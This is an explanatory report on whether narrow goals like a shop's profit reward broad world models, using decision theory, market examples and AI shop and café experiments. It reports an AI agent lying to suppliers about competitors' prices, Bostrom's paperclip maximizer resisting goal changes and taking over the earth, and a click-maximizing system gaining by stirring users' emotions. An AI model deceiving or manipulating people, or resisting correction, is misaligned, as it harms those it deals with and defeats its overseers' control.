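# Do Narrow Objectives Require Broad World Models?

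## What do "narrow objective" and "broad world model" mean?

Many goals that people set for AI systems specify a single quantity, such as a company's profit, the price in a deal, or how tightly a drug molecule binds to its target. Reaching such a goal can draw on knowledge of customers, courts, chemistry and much else that the goal doesn't mention. How much of that knowledge a system needs matters in AI safety, because a system that can predict people can also manipulate them, unlike one that can predict only stock levels.

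The instruction "maximize this shop's profit" is short, but many facts affect how best to carry it out. Stock levels, wholesale prices and estimates of how fast each product sells all help. It also helps to know that customers buy differently in a heatwave and in the week before payday, and that they resent some price rises but hardly notice others. The shop across the road might close. A supplier who blames a late delivery on the weather may be telling the truth, or may have sold the goods to someone else. Tax law determines which purchases count as expenses, and a fridge that fails over a weekend can wipe out a month's gains from better pricing.

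Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the AI company and Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI systems for safety, had the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Claude was told to "generate profits" and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It lost money in ways that had little to do with counting stock. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15. It charged $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. When an employee pointed out that this was absurd, Claude agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic blames many of the failures on missing tools and on the model's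 trained habit of agreeing with people, so the episode is better evidence of which facts affect a shop's profit than of what Claude failed to understand.

### Objective, world model, optimization power

An *objective* is whatever a system is scored on or tries to bring about, whether or not anything inside the system represents it. For the shop, it is the change in the cash balance. A *world model* is whatever in a system lets it predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. Its *breadth* is the range of things it can predict, which might be one board game or people, markets and laws. The *human model* is the part that predicts what people believe, want and do. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that an agent in an earlier Andon Labs vending test lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to gain leverage. Such a lie is only worth telling if one expects the supplier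 to react to it.

The notation of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, keeps objective and world model apart. In slightly simplified form, Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes an agent's problem as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{e,g}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_g(s_t,a_t)\right], \qquad s_{t+1}\sim p(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t,e).$$

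Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $a_t$ is the agent's action, $g$ is the task and $e$ is the environment. The policy $\pi$ picks an action based on the task and what the agent has observed and done so far. The reward $r_g$ encodes the objective. The world model is the system's estimate of $p$, which describes how the world moves from one state to the next. For the shop, $r_g$ is a one-line subtraction, but its shortness doesn't limit $p$, which depends on everything that can change the cash balance.

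A world model can capture only part of $p$. Zhu counts any learned representation that captures some aspects of an environment and supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Other researchers use the term even more loosely. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, trace its spread from models of the effects of an agent's actions to nearly anything that generates plausible futures, including video predictors. The difference matters to a shopkeeper setting prices. A model fitted to past sales estimates $P(\text{sales}\mid\text{price})$, but a pricing decision needs $P(\text{sales}\mid do(\text{price}))$, the distribution of sales when the shopkeeper *sets* the price. If the previous owner raised ice-cream prices every July, high prices and high sales go together in the records, and a model that merely continues the records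 will predict that raising the price in January lifts sales. The definition above includes the consequences of a system's own actions, so it follows the stricter usage.

*Optimization power* is how hard and how effectively a system searches for actions that raise its score. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on it. Rank all possible outcomes by preference, count those at least as good as the one the system achieved, and divide by the total. The power in bits is the base-two logarithm of the inverse of that fraction:

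$$\text{bits} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the one achieved}}.$$

Suppose a shop has 1,024 possible price lists and the agent picks one of the best four. That is 1/256 of the options, so the agent exerted 8 bits of optimizing power. This measure depends only on results, so it includes the contribution of the agent's knowledge: with a better world model, the same amount of searching reaches a smaller target. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) instead treats optimizing power as a number that starts at zero, where the agent leaves the distribution of outcomes unchanged. This suits the present question better, because the number can be raised while the world model is held fixed. Raising it does not make up for missing knowledge, though. Yu and colleagues recall an established finding from reinforcement learning, that planners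 choose exactly the plans about which their model is too optimistic.

### Four things people mean by "narrow"

"Narrow" is the most ambiguous of these terms. It can describe a goal whose score contains one quantity, a system that works in one subject area, a task with limits on time and resources, or a task done by a system with few permitted actions. These properties often occur without one another.

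The textbook sense of "narrow" refers to subject area, and it is hard to apply. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) cites the standard definition of narrow AI, intelligence confined to a single task or domain, but rejects it because "domain" means almost nothing if a language model is narrow because it "only does language". Attempts to classify actual systems show the same problem. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) puts large language models in the same domain-specific class as Go computers. A scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reviews, lists protein structure prediction as a narrow capability, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts models that make such predictions as general-purpose because people can adapt them to related jobs, such as finding where small molecules bind.

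Some of the trouble comes from using a two-way split at all. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replaced it with five levels, as *Defining AI Agents* notes. A system that masters board games is at level two, and one that can do every human cognitive task is at level five. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats the complexity of an agent's goals and the agent's generality as separate dimensions, alongside its autonomy and efficacy. Goal complexity here means how far an agent can pursue goals that it must break down into subgoals and plan for, however briefly those goals can be stated. A shop's profit is a goal of that kind, even though it is a single number.

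Limits on time and resources are a separate matter. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, observes that the objectives of ordinary software come with bounds on their purpose, scope of action, resources and side-effects. Self-driving software, for example, drives particular cars, usually on particular streets. A task with such limits is a *bounded task*. "Maximize this shop's profit" names one quantity and sets no bounds, while "Earn what you can by Friday with $500, and don't borrow" names the same quantity but limits the time, the starting money and the means of getting more.

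As for permitted actions, *How are AI agents used?* (2026) sorts the tools that AI agents use into narrow-purpose ones, such as retrieving data from one service, and general-purpose ones, such as operating a web browser. The sorting proved hard. Six human experts each labelled 100 bundles of tools, and agreement with the AI classifier's labels reached 72%, only "fair" by the usual statistic. A short list of actions can also reach a long way. Claude's shop had web search, email, notes, a chat channel with customers and control of the prices. Email looks like one action, but anyone who has it can ask other people to do almost anything. (In the trial the tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler.)

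From here on, a *narrow objective* is one that names a single quantity or task. The term doesn't yet imply anything about subject area, limits, permitted actions or what affects the quantity.

### Narrow and broad, crossed

With the terms fixed, objective and world model can vary independently, and each combination has an example.

| | Narrow world model | Broad world model |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow objective** | A chess engine | A translation system |
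| **Broad objective** | A game agent that can reach many different goals in one small simulated world | A general assistant |

A chess engine has one aim, and its world model covers only the board. A translation system also has one job, but the text may be about contract law or gallstones, and knowing something about the subject helps it choose the right word. A general assistant handles all kinds of requests, so it needs a broad world model.

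An example of the remaining cell is an agent in a simulated grid with doors, keys and coloured blocks. In Zhu's notation, the environment $e$ stays fixed while the task $g$ varies. The agent might have to fetch the red key, stack two blue blocks, or reach the far corner without opening a door. A single policy can take $g$ as an input and handle thousands of these tasks, and the agent predicts nothing outside the grid.

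Few systems combine broad objectives with narrow world models, because goals and models tend to grow together. Yu and colleagues describe a principle called value equivalence, by which two models are interchangeable for a given set of policies and value functions if they lead to the same updates in the agent's estimates of how good each situation is. Errors that don't affect those estimates do no harm, so a model can be wrong about a great deal and still suffice. But each added goal adds conditions, which rule out some models that were adequate before. An agent that only fetches keys can ignore the physics of blocks until it also has to stack them. In a grid, the model soon covers the whole grid, and further goals require nothing new of it. Outside a simulation, no such limit is apparent, and most people who want a system with many goals want it to pursue them in real places such as offices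 and kitchens.

So the cell mainly contains research agents in closed worlds, and their objectives are broad only relative to those worlds. A critic could fairly object that a thousand tasks in one grid world cover only one subject area.

### Require, reward, produce

"Profit needs a broad world model" can mean three things. It can mean that the objective *requires* a broad model, so that no system can meet it without one. It can mean that the objective *rewards* a broad model, so that having one improves the score. Or it can mean that training on the objective *produces* a broad model in a system that did not start with one.

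The first two are easy to state exactly. Let $V(M)$ be the best expected score that a system can reach with world model $M$, and let $c$ be the pass mark. Then

$$\text{require: } V(M) < c \text{ for every narrow } M, \qquad \text{reward: } V(M_{\text{broad}}) > V(M_{\text{narrow}}).$$

Whether an objective requires a broad world model depends on $c$, and a maximization goal doesn't set a value for $c$. So we can't say whether maximizing profit requires a broad model until someone specifies how much profit is enough.

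Andon Labs' later experiment, a café in Stockholm run by an AI agent called Mona, gives one example of an objective requiring a broad world model and one of an objective rewarding it. The firm told Mona to try to run the café profitably and to work out the operational details itself. Daily Sabah reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts and secured permits for food handling and outdoor seating. If success means having a café that may lawfully serve food, and nobody else files the applications, a system that can model only stock and prices will fail. Under those conditions, the objective requires a model that also covers at least the permit process.

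Kitchen knowledge, by contrast, affected only how much money the café made. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona, the AI, ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested using the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The café kept operating, and knowing more about eggs would have improved Mona's score by roughly the price of the eggs.

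The clearest example in Drexler's report of a narrow objective producing a broader model comes from machine translation. Google trained one network on 12 language pairs, with no more parameters than its single-pair model had. Researchers found that the network's internal encodings of sentences with the same meaning clustered together regardless of language, well apart from those of sentences with different meanings. Drexler reads this as a representation of meaning largely independent of any one language, which the network developed while being trained to translate. Such a representation is still far from a model of history or chemistry. Zhu raises the more ambitious possibility that training a language model only to predict the next word could give it an implicit model of the world, because text is full of descriptions of events, actions and their consequences.

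An objective that requires a broad model also rewards one, provided some broad model can meet it. But an objective can reward a broad model without requiring one, as the eggs show. Whether the objective produces a broad model is a separate question. Claude learned whatever it could predict about soft drinks and discounts in training, before anyone gave it a shop to run, so the instruction to make a profit did not produce that ability. The rest of this report keeps the three claims separate, because evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

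### Where the question comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), imagined a superintelligence whose sole goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. It resists any attempt to change that goal, and it turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Its objective is narrow because only the number of paperclips counts, but its world model is broad by definition. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills, which excludes the chess computer Deep Blue because it is smart in only one domain. The paperclip maximizer therefore has a broad model before anyone gives it a goal, so the example cannot show that making paperclips requires one. LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate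 has taken place, has a wiki entry called *paperclip maximizer* that also considers a version with roughly human-level intelligence. That version might pursue the same objective on the scale of a small business, by collecting paperclips, earning money to buy them, or starting to make them.

Drexler wrote his report between 2016 and 2018, largely in response to discussions in the AI safety community, where agents of Bostrom's kind were the usual model of advanced AI. He proposed replacing the single general agent with *comprehensive AI services*, a growing collection of systems that each perform tasks for a client and together cover anything a general agent could usefully do. Some of the services develop new services, so the collection can be general without any single service being general. Each service typically delivers a bounded result, with bounded resources, in a bounded time. Drexler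 holds that even a translation system with superhuman knowledge of the world could stay on its task. He worries instead about a system with that much knowledge pursuing an unbounded objective. His example is "unconstrained profit maximization by autonomous corporations", which he thinks could create enormous risks.

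## Why can a goal about one number reward knowledge of almost everything?

A shop's profit depends on things that aren't in the formula for profit, such as the weather and the shop across the road. Knowing about one of these things raises profit when it helps the owner make a better decision.

Suppose a shopkeeper must set the price of cold drinks on Friday evening, and hot and cool weekends are equally likely. The profit depends on both the price and the weather:

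| | Hot weekend | Cool weekend |
|---|---|---|
| **High price** | $300 | $40 |
| **Low price** | $200 | $100 |

Without a forecast, the shopkeeper does better charging the high price, which earns $170 on average, compared with $150 for the low price. With a perfect forecast, the shopkeeper charges the high price before hot weekends and the low price before cool ones, and earns $200 on average. The forecast is therefore worth $30 a weekend to a shopkeeper who cares only about money.

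### The value of a free fact

That $30 is the forecast's *value of information*, the gain in expected score from learning a fact before acting. For a fact $E$ with possible values $e$, available actions $a$ and score $U$, it is

$$\text{VoI}(E)=\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U\mid a,e]\;-\;\max_a \sum_e P(e)\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,e].$$

The first term is the average result of choosing the best action for each value of the fact. The second is the average result of the one action that does best across all the values. The difference is never negative. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz proves this by observing that the maximum of an average cannot exceed the average of the maxima. In the shop, someone who has heard the forecast can still charge whatever they would have charged without it.

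The result is usually named after I. J. Good, who published it in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. In 1953, the statistician David Blackwell compared imperfect sources and showed that one is at least as useful as another to every decision-maker, whatever the objective, exactly when the second is equivalent to a noisy copy of the first.

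The theorem applies to an ideal decision-maker acting alone. The fact must be free to learn, the decision-maker must update on it correctly and then pick the best action, and learning it must not change how well each action works. Other people's reactions can violate the last condition. Suppose the shopkeeper wants to insure a fridge, and a public test could reveal whether it will fail this year. Once everyone knows the result, the shopkeeper either can't get insurance because the fridge will fail or doesn't need it because the fridge won't. A shopkeeper who dislikes risk would therefore be better off without the test.

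A fact can also have a large effect on the score and still be worthless, because information has value only when it could change the decision. If the landlord waives next month's rent, profit might rise by $1,000, but the best price for cold drinks stays the same.

A world model lets a system use individual facts. For example, a forecast of hot weather helps a system set prices only if it can predict how heat changes sales at each price. Every subject the model covers adds to the facts the system can use to make better decisions.

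### Which facts are worth knowing?

A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing of a decision problem with arrows from causes to effects. One node is the decision, one or more make up the score, and the rest are other variables in the problem. An arrow from a variable to the decision means the decision-maker sees that variable before choosing. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that a known test on such diagrams finds every variable that the arrows alone can show to be worthless.

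In the shop's diagram, profit might depend on the shopkeeper's price, the weather, a regulator who may cap the price of drinks and fine anyone above the cap, and the rival's price, which can draw customers away. The rival's price depends in turn on the rival's costs. If the shopkeeper sees none of these things before choosing a price, all of them could be worth knowing. But if the shopkeeper has read the rival's price in the window, learning the rival's costs adds nothing, because in this diagram those costs affect profit only through that price. Similarly, once the regulator has published the cap, the politics behind it no longer matter for this weekend's price.

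To apply the test to a variable $X$, draw an arrow from $X$ to the decision $D$ and check whether

$$X \perp U^D \mid (\mathrm{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Pa}^D$ is everything the decision-maker sees and $U^D$ is the part of the score that the decision can affect. The symbol $\perp$ stands for *d-separation*, which means no open path connects the two sides. Seeing the middle variable closes a chain ($A \to B \to C$) or a fork ($A \leftarrow B \to C$). Where two arrows meet ($A \to B \leftarrow C$), the path starts closed, and seeing $B$ or one of its effects opens it. If the condition holds, $X$ has no value.

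The rule about meeting arrows matters to the shop if the rival follows the forecasts and raises prices before hot weekends. The rival's price then has two causes, and a high one might mean either heat or an expensive supplier. A shopkeeper with no forecast could use knowledge of the rival's costs to work out which, so the costs are worth knowing again until the shopkeeper gets a forecast. They also become useful again if the rival can answer a price cut with one of its own, because today's price doesn't show how low the rival can afford to go.

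So an objective rewards broad knowledge only when the information the system already has doesn't summarize the rest. (Friedrich Hayek argued that market prices provide such a summary for a whole economy, a claim the next section examines.) Hiding a summary can make other information useful. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a university predicts applicants' grades. Race affects which high school students attend, and the school affects their education and so their grades. A predictor given the school gains nothing from also being given race. If the designers hide the school, race becomes useful because it helps predict which school an applicant attended.

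If the test rules out a variable, that variable is worthless whatever the numbers are, but a variable that passes has value for only some of the numbers that fit the diagram. For example, the landlord's waiver passes if the diagram has a single node for profit, but the test rules it out if rent is a separate part of the score that the price of drinks can't affect. Everitt and colleagues also note that someone must already know the arrows, and that the diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is.

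A second test on the same diagrams identifies variables that a system might have reason to *change*. A variable passes only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the score. The weather is worth knowing but fails this test, since no price affects it. Variables that describe people often pass. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that chooses posts to win clicks. The posts influence users' opinions, which influence their clicks. If emotional users are easier to predict, the system might score higher by showing posts that stir strong emotions. An objective that rewards a model of people can therefore also reward influencing them.

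### What a fact is worth to a gambler

In one setting the value of a fact has an exact and simple size. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable wire. Suppose the bets are on a fair coin at even odds, and that each tip is right with probability $q$ and wrong with probability $p = 1-q$. The gambler stakes a fraction $\ell$ of all their money every time. A win multiplies the money by $1+\ell$ and a loss by $1-\ell$, so over many bets the growth rate, counted in doublings per bet, is

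$$G = q\log_2(1+\ell) + p\log_2(1-\ell).$$

The best stake is $\ell = q - p$, which gives

$$G_{\max} = 1 + p\log_2 p + q\log_2 q.$$

When the tips are right 80% of the time, the gambler should stake 60% of their money on each bet. The money then grows by 0.278 bits, or about 21%, per bet and doubles every three or four bets. When the tips are right 60% of the time, the best stake falls to 20%, and the money grows by only 0.029 bits, or about 2%, per bet, so it takes about 34 bets to double.

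These growth rates equal the *mutual information* between the tip and the coin, which is how much the tip reduces uncertainty about the outcome. A fair coin has one bit of uncertainty, and a tip that is right 80% of the time reduces this to 0.722 bits. The formula applies whether the tip is based on a court ruling, a harvest, a boardroom quarrel or anything else. Kelly suggested that the wire could stand for all the inside information available to an investor.

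The exact match between information and growth depends on the setting. The gambler must be able to reinvest winnings. Kelly contrasts this with a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. Tips that are right 80% of the time are then worth 60 cents a week to him, three times the 20 cents he gets from tips that are right 60% of the time. With reinvestment, the better tips produce nearly ten times the growth rate. *The Efficiency of Investment Information* (Erkip and Cover, 1998) cites a result by Barron and Cover that mutual information is only an upper limit on the extra growth in investment markets more generally, so a relevant fact can add less growth than its full number of bits.

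Kelly's formula also shows what happens when the gambler has a real fact and a bad model. Suppose the tips are right 60% of the time but the gambler thinks the figure is 80%, and so stakes 60% of their money. The growth rate becomes

$$0.6\log_2 1.6 + 0.4\log_2 0.4 \approx -0.122.$$

The gambler loses about 8% per bet and would have done better without the tips. Good's theorem guarantees a gain by the decision-maker's own estimates, but the decision-maker actually gains money only if those estimates are accurate enough. A broad world model that is overconfident about half of what it covers can earn less than a narrow one.

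### Costs and diminishing returns

Later tips usually add less than the first. If several independent sources are each right 80% of the time, the first adds 0.278 bits of growth, the second 0.182 and the third 0.133. The total can never exceed one bit, because that is all the uncertainty in the coin flip. Some facts are exceptions because they are useful only together, such as a coded message and its key.

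A forecaster can also run out of profitable bets while there are still facts to learn. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the founder of a forecasting company reports that his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. That is almost 16 doublings, which would take Kelly's gambler about 540 bets with tips that are right 60% of the time. The founder said the AI couldn't do the same again, because it had already taken the easy money and others with similar systems had started to compete for what was left.

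Gathering and processing facts also costs something. In 2003 the economist Christopher Sims proposed a theory of *rational inattention*, which treats attention as a channel with limited capacity. People in his model could look up almost anything, but they can absorb only so many bits, so they choose what to attend to and how closely. A common version of the theory puts a price $\lambda$ on each bit:

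$$\max\; \mathbb{E}[U] - \lambda\, I(X;S),$$

where $X$ is the state of the world and $S$ is what the decision-maker takes in. The shopkeeper should glance at a forecast that is worth $30, but shouldn't take a degree in meteorology to improve on it. Attending to less than everything is the best policy once attention has a price, and a narrow model can be the right one for a system whose attention is expensive.

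AI has made it much faster and cheaper to research a forecast. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a system from the company FutureSearch estimated a 7% chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. A human superforecaster, meaning someone with an exceptional record of predicting events, put the chance at 5–10%. A team of superforecasters might spend weeks on a question and charge tens of thousands of dollars. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) estimates that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. He works with another forecasting company, Preseen, whose agent did research that few human forecasters would have thought worth the effort, such as reading election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia and following Vatican newsletters for one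 about the Pope's travels.

### Does social prediction have a low ceiling?

Even when paying attention to more information takes little effort, it doesn't help if the outcome is random. A tip unrelated to the coin has zero mutual information with it, and no bet based on the tip yields any growth. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that some important human tasks are close to that limit, with a high "irreducible error", and that people already perform them nearly as well as anyone could. Their two examples are forecasting and persuasion. In the passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly when the humans work in teams, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

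If they are right, a model of society much better than a skilled person's would bring little extra reward in these areas. A narrow model might still do poorly, because even a good human forecaster knows a great deal about elections, armies and central banks.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, objects that a plateau in human performance is weak evidence that the world itself imposes a limit. Its example is protein structure prediction, where people had levelled off at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. It argues that nobody can tell how random the world is from a position of lesser understanding. The objection is fair, but it shows only that such a ceiling can be illusory. Only evidence from forecasting itself can show whether the ceiling there is illusory too.

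The newest results are still consistent with the forecasting prediction, but only barely. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters at the website Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck ($p = 0.935$). They had won by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

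A tie between people and machines at forecasting could mean that both are near a ceiling, or that machines are passing the human level as they improve. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives about 70% odds to the second possibility. It responds to an argument by Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3–6% on sports results and box-office takings. The post replies that leagues make sport unpredictable by using salary caps and draft systems to keep teams even, and that forecasters of world events have already improved on guesswork by about three times as much as the markets did in sport. It then makes three rough guesses at how much better the best possible AI could be. If a market of skilled humans stood at 50% and the event then happened, such an AI would on average have given the event a probability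 between 54% and 62%. The guesses rest on analogies, including one with how far chess engines have surpassed human champions, so they show little more than that a useful gain is possible even under a modest ceiling.

It also matters how the machines reached a tie. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes a July 2026 announcement by the Forecasting Research Institute that several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment, which provides its own superforecasters' forecasts to clients, objects that the human scores date from July 2024 and come from people working largely alone. It also cites the institute's earlier finding that forecasts by the language model GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. A market price sums up what thousands of bettors know, so a system that can read it can score well while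 knowing little else. Good Judgment reports that its forecasters beat the market on US interest rates in September 2025, when they put the chance of a cut at 100% and the market stayed in the low 90s. If so, forecasters could still gain by knowing more than the price. But copying can't explain every success by a machine, since the founder's AI could not have profited at the market's expense by copying its prices.

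The prediction has fared worse on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems faced opponents including professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI persuaded people more reliably even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and stood to win £1,000 bonuses. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. This is close to the case Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, since donors give up money, but it doesn't quite match because many are glad they gave.

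When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, coached experts could match its persuasiveness. Its lead came from producing more information quickly, which a system can do only if it has plenty to say on whatever issue comes up. So the objective of shifting one person's view on one question rewarded knowledge of the whole subject.

The reward for knowledge is smaller outside the laboratory. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some participants a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants by 0.36, about ten times as much. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence so far of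 superhuman persuasion in everyday use, and Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks the AIs' advantage probably doesn't carry over. In Kalla's experiment, the main obstacle seems to have been getting people to argue about the policy at all. Knowing more facts about the policy would not remove that obstacle, but a better model of what people like to talk about might.

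### Why "requires" is harder to show

A single fact outside the narrow model can show that an objective rewards a broader one, if it would improve a decision enough to justify the resources needed to learn and use it. For the shop, a weather forecast and a few lines of arithmetic were sufficient. Objectives like profit depend on so many things that such facts are rarely hard to find, although each may be worth very little.

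To show that an objective *requires* a broad model, we have to rule out every narrow model that might meet the target, including those that rely on someone else's summary. Some theorems do this for certain agents, under conditions that a later section sets out. The shop's objective doesn't require a broad model. If success means an average of $150 a weekend, the shopkeeper can charge the high price every time, make $170 and ignore the weather. If it means $190, the shopkeeper needs some way to tell hot weekends from cool ones, but a good forecast on a phone is enough, and the price in the rival's window might be too.

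## How much of the world must a profit-maximizer understand?

How much a firm has to know depends on its position in the market, meaning how far its own decisions move the price and whether anyone reacts to them. A market simple enough to solve by hand shows the differences. Suppose the price at which buyers take *Q* crates of a drink per day is

$$P = 12 - Q$$

dollars, and each crate costs the seller $2. At $12 nobody buys, and each dollar off the price sells one more crate.

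### One market, three positions

When hundreds of firms sell the same drink, no single firm can change the price. Economists call such a firm a *price-taker*. It compares the market price with its own cost of $2, ships as much as it can while the price is higher, and stops if the price is lower. Competition drives the price down to $2, where the firms together sell ten crates and only cover their costs. None of them needs to know the formula for demand or why people buy drinks.

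In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) described how prices coordinate a whole economy, and he was struck by "how little the individual participants need to know" to do the right thing. For example, when a source of tin dries up or someone finds a new use for the metal, the price rises and tin users everywhere cut back, though most of them never learn which of the two happened. Hayek thought participants still have local knowledge that no planner could collect, like that of a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty freighters. Because of prices, the shipper doesn't have to know everyone else's local facts too.

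Prices don't contain everything a company needs to know, though. Today's price of tin isn't enough to decide whether to build a smelter that will run for twenty years. Someone also has to gather the information that prices reflect. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) argues that if prices already reflected all information, nobody would pay to gather it, and prices would then have no information to reflect. A price-taker can get by with a narrow world model partly because other people in the market have broader ones.

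A monopolist has no market price to read, because the only price is the one it sets. Its daily profit is

$$(P-2)(12-P) = 25 - (P-7)^2.$$

The best price is $7, at which the firm sells five crates and makes $25. The firm has to know how buyers respond to price to find it, but because the loss grows with the square of the error, a price that is ten cents off costs only one cent a day. If the firm wrongly believes that some buyers would pay up to $16, it charges $9, sells three crates and still makes $21. It could also find a good price without any theory of demand, by raising the price a little each week until profit stops growing.

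With two sellers, each has to think about the other. In a model that the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, each firm decides how much to ship, and the price then settles where everything sells. The first firm's profit, and the quantity that makes it largest, are

$$q_1(10-q_1-q_2), \qquad q_1=\frac{10-q_2}{2}.$$

So a firm's best shipment depends on how much it predicts its rival will ship. If both firms predict correctly, each ships 3.33 crates, the price is $5.33 and each makes $11.11. A firm that ignores its rival and ships the monopolist's five crates makes only $8.33 if the rival ships 3.33.

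The prediction can be very crude. Suppose each firm assumes that the other will repeat its last shipment, without considering what the other wants or believes. If one starts by shipping five crates, the other ships 2.5, the first then ships 3.75, the second ships 3.13, and both are soon close to 3.33.

A firm can even earn more by not predicting its rival. If the first firm ships five crates every day whatever its rival does, and the rival notices, the rival's best reply is 2.5 crates. The first firm then makes $12.50, more than it would make by predicting its rival perfectly and adjusting. Good's theorem doesn't apply here because the rival reacts to the first firm's behavior.

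The two firms could both make $12.50 by agreeing to ship 2.5 crates each, which raises the price to the monopolist's $7. But a firm that ships 3.75 crates while its partner keeps the agreement makes $14.06 and leaves the partner $9.38, so each would be tempted to cheat. The agreement lasts only if cheating lowers a firm's later profits. If the two go back to competing permanently after any cheating, a firm does better to keep the agreement as long as it values tomorrow's dollar at 53 cents or more today. To judge whether collusion will work, a firm needs to predict whether its partner would notice cheating, how the partner would respond, and whether the authorities would discover the agreement, since price-fixing is usually illegal.

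| Position | Price | Profit per firm | What the firm has to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-taker | $2 | $0 | Nothing, if it can see the market price and knows its own costs |
| Monopolist | $7 | $25 | How buyers respond to its price |
| One of two competing rivals | $5.33 | $11.11 | Buyers, and what the rival will ship |
| One of two colluding rivals | $7 | $12.50 | Buyers, the rival's loyalty and the authorities |

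### The law as something a firm can change

So far the firms have taken the rules as given. Suppose the government charges the monopolist a levy of $1 per crate. Its cost rises to $3, its best price to $7.50, and its profit falls to $20.25. Knowing how to get the levy repealed is worth up to $4.75 a day, more than the $4 lost by the monopolist with the badly wrong idea of demand. Getting a repeal takes knowledge of legislators, ministries, newspapers and voters, none of which appear in the formula for profit. The unconstrained corporations that Drexler warned about would benefit from that knowledge.

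The reward for this knowledge also depends on how much competition the firm faces. If there are two rivals, the levy cuts each one's profit from $11.11 to $9, so a repeal is worth $2.11 to each. If a campaign costs $3 a day, neither will pay for it alone, although the repeal would be worth $4.22 to them together. Price-takers gain nothing from a repeal in the long run, because the levy raises the market price from $2 to $3 and they only cover their costs either way.

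Real tax campaigns involve far larger sums. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, studied a one-time US tax break on profits that multinational companies brought home from abroad. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby* (2009) reports that some 840 firms brought back more than $312 billion, taxed at a top rate of 5.25%, and that firms that lobbied for the break gained $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying. The drugmaker Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and gained more than $2 billion.

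Those returns overstate what a firm can expect from lobbying. The researchers chose a campaign that succeeded, and a failed one returns nothing. Companies that hadn't lobbied for the lower rate could also use it, so a firm's own spending didn't produce all of its tax saving, just as one crate seller's campaign would also help its rival. Without the tax break, some of the money might also have stayed abroad, untaxed.

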